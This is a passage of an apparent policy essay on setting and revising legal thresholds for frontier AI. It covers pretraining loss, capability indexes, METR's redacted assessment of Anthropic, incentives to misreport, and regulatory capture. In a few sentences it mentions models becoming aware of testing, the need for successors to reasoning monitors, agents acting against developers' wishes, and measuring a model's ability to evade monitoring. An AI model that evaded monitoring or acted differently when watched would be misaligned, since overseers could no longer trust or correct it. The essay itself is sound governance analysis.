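*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's prediction of "further transformative capabilities" once loss reached about 0.68 to 0.70. He did not know what they would be and warned that companies might not be testing for them. He also expected today's methods of checking a model's behaviour to get worse, and models to become more aware of when people are testing or training them. Before crossing one of his proposed common limits, companies would have to reach a concrete milestone, such as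 a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He also warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, according to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while and connected it to a promise that OpenAI and its rivals had made at the White House (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check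 those controls, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which is the promise Altman cited. They could use these meetings to agree on a common measure, but the accord creates no new legal duties, and none of the four layers requires them to publish a measurement. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

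### Seven times faster

Two days after Pachocki's post, Cotra and Denain (2026) published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR of the figures. They fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast.

A change of that size would greatly affect any limit based on loss. OpenAI would have needed about eleven months to cross the window Pachocki described, from 0.70 to 0.68, at the old pace, but only about seven weeks at the new one. A regulator that measured loss once a year could easily miss the whole crossing.

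The curve may be unreliable. OpenAI measured loss on code from its own codebase and acknowledged that it had little text to test on. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape came from the way OpenAI measured it. He also pointed out that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code without making them better at everything else. Mowshowitz thought a measurement error possible but unlikely.

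In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models with public weights on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and his conclusions were the same whichever he used. OpenAI's models may behave differently, so this is not conclusive, but the choice of code alone probably does not explain a sevenfold change.

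Mowshowitz notes that before the break, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss despite being released almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable because OpenAI had improved its later training and taught its models to reason at length. A regulator who watched only loss would have concluded that the frontier barely moved from 2023 to late 2025.

### One text, two tokenizers

Critics soon pointed out that nobody could compare OpenAI's figures with another company's. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a model reads it, and each company's tokenizer does this differently. Davidmanheim observed that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token.

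For example, suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 900 for each. If one company's tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's cuts it into 1,300, their models have losses of 0.90 and 0.69 respectively. The second model would already be inside Pachocki's window although it predicts no better than the first.

OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard. They were right about the adjustment, since dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same result. Ivanov also used a measure that does not depend on the tokenizer. Part of Davidmanheim's complaint was that a company that wants a common rule should not leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs correcting.

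The choice of text is harder to fix. A company that tests on its own code cannot let competitors see the test, and its models have probably trained on similar code. Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) criticised the habit of testing on one body of text and assuming the result held for others. With colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, they built Paloma, a test that measures loss separately in 546 domains, including the 100 largest discussion groups on Reddit and a range of programming languages. A shared test like this would show whether a company's models had improved generally or only at predicting one sort of text.

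### Kaplan's reply

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain why loss was a poor measure. He complained that the company preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan met most of these requests on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, and gave three reasons why it would make a poor limit by itself. Anthropic also measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

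Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a developer rewards it for good results. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The gap was wider among OpenAI's models.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
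|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on the index but only 0.002 apart in loss. A rule prohibiting models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four.

Kaplan also warned that a company can change its loss by changing how it organises training or formats the test. Finally, a limit on loss would push companies to shift effort to reinforcement learning, which he thought could be more dangerous.

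Ivanov's study gives a rough idea of how much a limit on loss would leave untouched. His 19 models date from January 2025 to July 2026 and range from 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. He fitted an equation in which a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on its loss and its release date:

score = a + b × loss + c × date

Scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal loss (the value of c), with a 95 per cent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that progress (52 per cent) would have continued if loss had stopped falling.

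Ivanov concluded that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if his result applies to the leading companies' models. But the developers of the models he studied were free to improve both pretraining and later training. Companies under a cap could respond as Kaplan predicted, by moving money and researchers into later training, which the cap would not limit. The slowdown would then be smaller.

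Kaplan proposed several measures instead of one: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also said Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others. A combination is harder to game and would have caught o3, but somebody again has to decide how much each measure counts and what to do when they disagree, a problem that using loss had partly solved.

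### How a capability index works

Of all these measures, outsiders already use a capability index most, because they can calculate one from public test results. As the web notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, the index uses item response theory, a method that examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers. In the version from Ho and colleagues' work, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

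score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results at once. This works even if some models have not been tested on every benchmark, as long as there is enough overlap in the benchmarks used.

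The formula also shows why an index needs new benchmarks. If α is 1 and a model's capability rises from D to D + 1, its score goes from 50 to 73 per cent, which any tester would notice. A rise from D + 3 to D + 4 moves the score only from 95 to 98 per cent, a change that a few badly written questions could hide. Scores on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, levelled off in this way. According to Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 in 2023, but GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93.

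Two organisations can use the same method and still get different scales. According to unofficial notes on Epoch AI, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and added its own tests. Its version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so a score of 140 on Anthropic's index is not equivalent to 140 on Epoch's, and a law that refers to an index has to specify which organisation's index it means.

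The larger gap is between the models outsiders can test and the most advanced models that exist. OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model that is well ahead of GPT-6.2, the company's best released model. An index built from public results would place the frontier at GPT-6.2 or a rival's equivalent until somebody tested the internal model. If pretraining is now improving as fast as METR's analysis suggests, a few months between training and release hides much more progress than it did in 2024.

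Companies can give outsiders access to their models before release. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Except where noted, the information redacted from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was not important to its conclusions. METR was studying the risk that AI agents might act against their developers' wishes, rather than ranking the companies, but the exercise shows that four competitors were willing to give the same evaluator access to their best models at the same time.

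### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, was a harder test of openness. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

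The headline estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, relied heavily on Anthropic's capability index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

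METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but it was very unsure and thought other causes had probably contributed to the jump in late 2025. A law that applied only when AI itself had doubled the pace of research would require a yes-or-no decision based on this guess.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

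An earlier report shows how much an outsider can miss. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was the factor in its early-warning threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less confident in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it called a figure above two plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

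In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Someone who had read only the public version would have had no reason to suspect that they might have crossed it.

Secrecy was only part of the difficulty, though. METR saw the redacted evidence and still gave a range from 1.3 to 3. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain too. With full access, a regulator could catch a company that reported 1.3 when its records suggested 2.5, but could not distinguish 1.9 from 2.1.

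The secrecy may also ease once one company discloses. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that the unredacted METR report contained Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic withheld the figures in November and published them in December, after OpenAI had disclosed first. Disclosure helps a company's rivals, but the company loses much less if they disclose too.

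### Reasons to misreport

Once a measurement determines legal duties, the companies that supply it have a reason to influence it. A developer just above a capability threshold gains by appearing slightly less capable. Under a compute threshold that falls as methods improve, every developer gains by making its methods look less efficient, because the threshold then stays higher.

A frontier-relative line can give the leading company a reason to overstate or understate its best score. Suppose again that the law covers models within ten points of the best score, and the leader's newest model really scores 170. If the leader reports 175, the line moves from 160 to 165, and its own older model at 162 is no longer covered. If it reports 165, the line falls to 155, and a rival with a model at 157 has to comply. Either way, the leader's report changes the obligations of other companies, which cannot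 check it.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought a company could easily make its loss look worse while barely harming the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim agreed that a company could do this deliberately, but thought most other plausible measures were easier to manipulate. Nobody has tested either view on a company with a legal reason to manipulate its loss, so the published curves are weak evidence of how loss would behave if regulators set a limit on it.

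Developers also have reasons to be truthful. They want customers and investors to think their models lead the industry, and a company that advertises a record score will struggle to persuade a regulator that its model is ordinary. This helps with released models but does little for internal ones, which a company can keep quiet about until it has a product to sell.

Governments face similar temptations, with higher stakes. A state might understate what its best models can do to avoid inspections or to keep a military advantage. It might overstate their abilities to deter an enemy, or to convince other parties that a lower limit would come too late. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and American intelligence forecast hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped the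 Americans cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 missiles ready to launch.

### What one state could learn about another

Satellites can photograph data centres, as they could missile sites. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs roughly 150 megawatts, along with cooling equipment and power lines that are hard to hide. Outsiders can also estimate how many chips a country has from sales and export records.

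A count of chips gives an upper limit on training compute. At the efficiency Meta reported for Llama 3.1, 100,000 H100s working for 90 days could perform roughly 3 × 10^26 operations. If the treaty limit were 10^27, other states could be fairly sure that this site alone had not exceeded it in that time. If the limit were 10^26, they would know only that the site could have exceeded it, since the chips might have been answering customers' questions instead of training a model.

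Chip counts don't measure algorithmic progress. Two countries with the same number of chips could have models of very different capability if one has better methods. Counting other states' chips is therefore a reasonable way to check a compute limit, but a poor way to locate the frontier.

Spies might learn more, such as that a laboratory has a new model and what its researchers think of it. But a government usually cannot show other states this evidence without exposing its source, and a treaty body could hardly set a limit for everyone on one party's word. Intelligence is more useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

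Inspectors could count chips, examine records of what the chips had run, and give an agreed test to the models they found. They could do none of this at sites they did not know about. Until 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq pursued a secret programme to enrich uranium. States later gave the agency wider powers to look for undeclared activities. An AI inspectorate would need similar powers from the start, because copying a model to another building takes far less time than moving an enrichment plant.

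### Common tests, audits and access

A common test would settle the dispute about comparing companies. An independent body could collect text written after every participating model finished training. The text would cover many subjects and kinds of writing, and the body would replace it regularly. Each company would run the test under supervision on its own premises, so that neither the model nor the text had to leave. The body would calculate loss per character. Ivanov's results suggest using a mixture of texts, since his three mixtures gave more consistent results than individual collections.

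The same body would also have to test the finished models, because loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning. After a year or two, legislators would know whether loss and capability move together closely enough for a formula to use only one of them. OpenAI's figures for 2023 to 2025 suggest they do not, and a common test would show whether other companies' models followed the same pattern.

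Audits could cover the inputs. Dean and Larsen propose that each AI company log every job on its chips, with the user, chip type and hours used. The company would convert the hours to a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In their example, 64 per cent of a company's compute goes to research that increases capabilities, 19 per cent to serving customers, 4 per cent to filters against misuse and 4 per cent to other research, while 7 per cent is idle.

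The boundary of capabilities research is hard to define, so the proposed audit would include any work that increases capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The audit would show how much effort a company was putting into moving the frontier, but not how far that effort had moved it. Its main value for a threshold is that a company could no longer hide a large training run by leaving it out of its report.

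Anthropic has started to publish something similar. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. For now, readers have to trust the company's own numbers. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei has also proposed embedded evaluators with employee-like access as a principle for legislation.

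Companies will resist this access if secrets leak. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who knows what, which reduces the harm that any one employee could do. METR has also suggested that developers report on unreleased models. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* lists government bodies, outside researchers and trusted intermediaries as possible audiences. METR recognised that a duty to report risks could discourage companies from looking for them. Mandatory tests would reduce this problem, because a company could not avoid a bad result by declining to run the test.

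A public threshold also requires a published measurement, so the arrangement between METR and Anthropic, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information, including measurements, would have to change. Under a law with an indexed or frontier-relative threshold, evaluators would need the right to publish the measurement and its margin of error, while the company could still withhold how it had built the model. Rivals would learn how far ahead the leader was, which companies consider valuable in itself, but not how to catch up.

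## Can a technical body revise the line without being captured?

Even with a published measurement, somebody has to decide what the new threshold should be. Legislators or treaty parties could leave that to a technical body, such as an expert committee that advises them or an agency that sets the number itself. The danger is capture, in which the companies or governments with the most at stake steer the body's decisions towards their own interests, which can happen even if no member is bribed or dishonest.

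### How capture works

The economist George Stigler described the bluntest form of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually get the regulation they want and benefit most from it. ProMarket (2021) traces part of his reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that a small group with a lot to gain organises more easily than a large group in which each member has little to lose. Companies therefore lobby, pay for election campaigns and offer jobs to politicians who leave office, while consumers mostly do nothing. A few AI developers could each gain billions of dollars from a higher threshold, while everyone else would share the added risk.

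Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". People now also use the phrase for subtler influences. Experts who trained alongside a company's researchers, read the same papers and may work with them again can come to see a problem as the company does, even if no one offers them anything.

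A body can also depend on companies for data and technical skill, which can bias its decisions even if every member is honest. Suppose a committee wants to know by what factor training efficiency grows each year. The companies have ten internal estimates: 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 20. The median is 7.5, but the companies submit only the five lowest, whose median is 5. If the committee divides a compute threshold by 5 each year, after two years the threshold will be 2.25 times as high as it would have been using the median of all ten. The members' declarations of interest would not reveal this bias, because it comes from the companies' selection of genuine estimates.

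### Refrigerants and strawberries

Industry experts have long sat on the Montreal Protocol's technical committees, and for CFCs this worked well. Engineers from companies that used them helped the committees identify substitutes early. Electronics makers, for example, soon found other ways to clean circuit boards. These companies knew that CFC production would end, so they needed replacements that worked, and the large chemical companies could profit by selling them.

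Methyl bromide was a harder case, because its makers and many American growers opposed the ban. Strawberry and tomato growers used the pesticide to sterilise soil. Developed countries had to phase it out by 2005, except for "critical uses". Under criteria from 1997, a use could qualify if losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market and growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Countries submit requests, the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee assesses them, and the treaty's parties decide.

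The committee's parent body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), published the totals in its *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

| Year of use | Tonnes requested | Tonnes exempted |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,700 | 16,050 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 |
| 2020 | 111 | 83 |
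| 2024 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The total rose in 2015 because the phase-out deadline for developing countries arrived that year. The only request for 2025 was 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery in Canada.

Critics think growers and the US government influenced the early decisions. *Sociology in Global Environmental Governance?* (Gareau, 2017) quotes from recorded notes of the meetings. In November 2003, David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, told the parties that the committee had found inadequate support for two-thirds of the American request. The US delegation warned that a refusal could break up the domestic coalition supporting its environmental diplomacy. Four months later, the committee recommended granting exemptions and endorsed an American suggestion. A European delegate compared the process to "some kind of auction system". The United States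 may have supplied better evidence during those four months, so the sequence alone does not prove that pressure worked.

The amounts are harder to explain away. PAN North America, which campaigns against pesticides, reports that American use had fallen to 30 per cent of its 1991 level by 2002. Yet the parties authorised 37 per cent of the 1991 level for 2005, according to the US government's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. Growers had predicted serious losses without the chemical, but Mayfield and Norman (2012) found in *Moving away from methyl bromide* that Californian strawberry growers' yields, acreage, exports and revenues all rose as they used less of it.

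The committee's defenders can point to a meeting in Prague later in 2004. American officials there called the committee's conclusions "arbitrary", and Doniger, who had criticised the American request a year earlier, praised it for "standing its ground", as PAN North America reported. The United States received less than it asked for in every year from 2005 to 2009. In 2006 a congressional subcommittee held a hearing on whether the process served American interests (House Committee on Government Reform, *Methyl Bromide*, 2006).

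Both accounts could be right, because the committee cut requests that users and their governments had written. It could reduce a request from 39 to 37 per cent of the 1991 level and still achieve little if users had managed with 30 per cent three years earlier. The exemptions for 2005 to 2014 came to about 59,000 tonnes, all for developed countries whose deadline had passed. They may also have prolonged the need for more. Julie Guthman of UC Santa Cruz argues that Californian growers were slow to develop substitutes because they felt no need for them.

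The 1997 criteria also favoured users, because they included disruption to markets, and even a fully independent committee would have had to apply them. Wolverton (2014), in *Retrospective evaluation of costs associated with methyl bromide critical use exemptions*, cites a criticism that the committee neglected the costs to health and the environment.

The committee still lacks basic data on stocks, because only countries that apply for exemptions have to report them. TEAP thinks unreported stocks may amount to about 1,000 tonnes, some 350 times the Canadian request. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it learned only about the models companies chose to declare.

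### Sixty experts in Brussels

The AI Act's scientific panel could advise the EU on moving its AI threshold. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms, and most work in universities, according to the European Commission. The members include Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the proposal to use benchmarks to identify high-impact models.

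Governments pressed the Commission into accepting national quotas for the panel before it had any members, according to *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025). Each EU country normally gets at least one seat and at most three, and at least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, doubted that all of the smallest countries could supply specialists in advanced AI.

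The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members, during their terms, from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare other relevant interests, including those of close relatives, and the Commission must publish the declarations. The regulation sets no waiting period for people who have recently left a company, such as Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, or for members who join one afterwards. A past job is weak evidence of bias, since a former employee may be a company's best-informed critic, but the rules leave the Commission to judge whether it makes someone biased.

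An earlier draft would have required members to have no conflicts of interest, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties wanted such a rule, and warned in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academic research to influence regulators indirectly. Zenner replied in effect that the best researchers often have research grants or testing contracts from industry, and that this is acceptable if enough members have no such ties. The EU's food safety agency, EFSA, is stricter. Its *Trusted science* describes unconditional restrictions on experts who work for or invest in the food industry.

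The panel has little power of its own. Issuing a qualified alert takes a majority of the members, or 31 votes if all seats are full. The AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert and may close it without acting. A member who wants information from a company needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office can still refuse to request it. The regulation provides pay for tasks the AI Office requests, but not for alerts that members prepare on their own initiative.

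These rules make it hard for a company to gain much by influencing a few members. They also make the panel depend on the Commission, which chooses who works on each task and provides the secretariat. The Commission has its own reasons for caution. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation.

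The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss of control over AI models, and then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, mentions no qualified alert. Six months is too short to judge the panel's independence, and its advice on the compute threshold would be a better test.

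Companies had more direct opportunities to influence the detailed rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that more than half the members of the European committee writing AI standards came from companies or consultancies. It also complained that model developers had separate workshops with the experts drafting the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Neither fact proves that companies got the text they wanted, and the drafters needed technical advice. But other groups had fewer chances to correct what companies told the drafters.

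### Borrowed data, borrowed skill

The European authorities' attempts to examine Anthropic's Mythos model show how regulators can depend on companies. After the model's debut in April 2026, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission officials then travelled to San Francisco to ask for access (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic offered the cybersecurity agency access around the end of May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). A month later, following an American export ban, the agency still had no effective access, the Commission confirmed, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

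The Commission's position improved in August, when it gained the power to demand information and access. A fine gives a company a reason to comply, but it cannot help if the company's own government forbids compliance. A treaty would have to require governments to allow such access.

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That could be enough to measure regularly. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, so repeating it twice a year at five companies would take about 280 person-weeks, or roughly six people working full-time. Recruiting those six may be harder, because the Commission hires many specialists as contract agents, whose basic pay starts at roughly €50,000 a year, while leading companies have advertised base salaries above $300,000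 for researchers and usually add shares.

Low pay strengthens two of the mechanisms of capture. An underpaid official has more reason to impress a future employer, and an office that cannot recruit specialists has to rely on the companies' analysis. A small measurement team paid close to market rates would cost little, since even at $500,000 each, six people would cost $3 million a year.

### Who pays the evaluator

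Governments can also rely on private evaluators, but then someone has to choose and pay them. Anthropic's draft federal bill would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and let developers pay them as long as the payment did not affect their independence, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). An evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, even if nothing in the contract encourages this.

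The AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* envisages evaluators free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. This standard, if applied strictly, would exclude anyone who depends on a developer's fees.

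The best evidence on payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned some of 473 factories to a different system. A central fund paid their auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution.

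The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial does not isolate the effect of payment. Measuring smoke is also simpler than testing an AI model, where two honest evaluators can disagree. Still, an AI law could easily copy the whole arrangement. Developers would pay a levy into a public fund, and a regulator would assign the evaluators and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

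### Pressure in both directions

Stigler's theory predicts that companies will want less regulation, or regulation that hurts their rivals. Companies can want opposite things from an AI threshold. If compliance costs $2 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $50 million spends 4 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion spends 0.004 per cent. A leading developer might therefore accept a low line because it burdens smaller rivals more, which is the advantage Sacks warned about. A developer with unusually efficient methods might prefer a high compute line that exempts its own models.

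Nobody can identify capture just from whether a threshold is raised or lowered. A technical body could adopt Anthropic's proposed 10^25 FLOP, for example, because companies pressed for it or because the evidence supported it.

In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), Richard Epstein argued that interest groups still shape regulation but that industry often comes second. Governments can be the stronger influence. France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold for the sake of their companies, and the US government pressed the growers' case under the Montreal Protocol. Government pressure is a larger danger to a treaty body than company lobbying, because governments are the parties it restrains. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* makes a similar complaint about the United Nations' panel, whose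 members governments appoint from a shortlist by the Secretary-General.

Campaign groups can slant the evidence too. If a group wanted a lower threshold and submitted only the five highest estimates from the earlier example, the median would be 12, and after two years the threshold would be about 2.6 times too low. If both sides made submissions, the committee would see all ten estimates, but campaign groups rarely have access to a company's internal estimates.

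### Safeguards and their record

Disclosure of interests is the most common safeguard. The methyl bromide committee also excludes members from discussing a request they helped to prepare or in which they have a financial or professional interest, according to the Ozone Secretariat. This deals with the most obvious conflicts but has little effect on the outlook members share, and 21 of the 39 had served for at least five years when the parties reviewed the committee. Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were high. Advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

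A cooling-off period would stop members from taking a job with a company soon after deciding on its threshold. This would remove one of the rewards Stigler described, but researchers whose skills go out of date quickly might refuse to serve if they had to stay out of industry for two years.

The ozone committees offer some support for mixed membership, because they included users of CFCs who knew which substitutes would work. After the early disputes, the parties reformed the methyl bromide committee. The Ozone Secretariat's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference* set a goal of drawing about half the committee's members from developing countries and gave preference to people who had used more than one alternative to the chemical. An AI body could likewise look for people who had tested models from several developers. But mixed membership cannot give the body information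 that only companies have.

Independent measurement can help protect a technical body from capture, and the evidence for it is stronger than for any other safeguard here. In Gujarat, repeated checks were part of a system that made auditors more honest. Independent research on strawberries contradicted the growers' forecasts, though only after the parties had granted most of the exemptions. A body with its own tests and access to models can compare its results with what companies submit. It can also require companies to submit every internal estimate instead of a selection, and penalise those that leave some out.

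The reformed methyl bromide committee also has to publish its assumptions and reasoning, and the parties must approve its standard assumptions each year. Exemptions continued to fall after this change, but growers were also finding alternatives, so we cannot tell from the figures how much publishing the reasons helped. The committee must cite evidence that alternatives are feasible when it recommends a cut, which makes refusing a request more work than granting it and may have discouraged stricter decisions. A body that revises an AI threshold should have to give equally full reasons for raising it, lowering it and leaving it unchanged.

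Limits on the size and direction of changes reduce what anyone can gain from capture. Parties to the ozone treaty agreed that later methyl bromide requests should avoid increasing consumption except in unforeseen circumstances. American authorisations then fell every year, from 37 per cent of the 1991 level in 2005 to 16.7 per cent in 2009. A one-way rule still allows pressure for changes in the permitted direction. Under the FRONTIER Act's upward-only rule, a company could benefit from influencing the Under Secretary if it wanted an exemption, but not if it wanted to burden smaller rivals.

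The default may have mattered more. Methyl bromide use had to stop unless a new exemption was granted, so growers had to make their case repeatedly. Under the EU's AI Act, the 10^25 threshold remains in force if the Commission does nothing, and anyone who wants a change has to make the case. A compute limit that fell on a set date unless the technical body justified keeping it would put that burden on companies, as the phase-out did. The methyl bromide record supports such a default, though the default's effect cannot be separated from that of better substitutes. A default also gives those who prefer it a reason to obstruct the body, so it should be one that the legislators or treaty parties could accept.

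Courts can enforce some of these rules. The ICCL cited *D&A Pharma* (2024), in which a drug company successfully challenged an EU decision over the impartiality of the experts involved. The threat of such a ruling gives the Commission a reason to screen its panel carefully, although companies can afford to sue more easily than most of their critics. Courts may offer less help against a treaty body. When the NRDC challenged the American methyl bromide exemptions, a federal appeals court rejected the case because certain decisions under the Montreal Protocol do not have the force of law in the United States, according to Wiley Rein & Fielding, the law firm that represented the chemical's producers. An AI treaty would have the same problem unless its parties wrote the body's decisions into national law or created a tribunal to review them.

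## How much predictability does a moving line cost?

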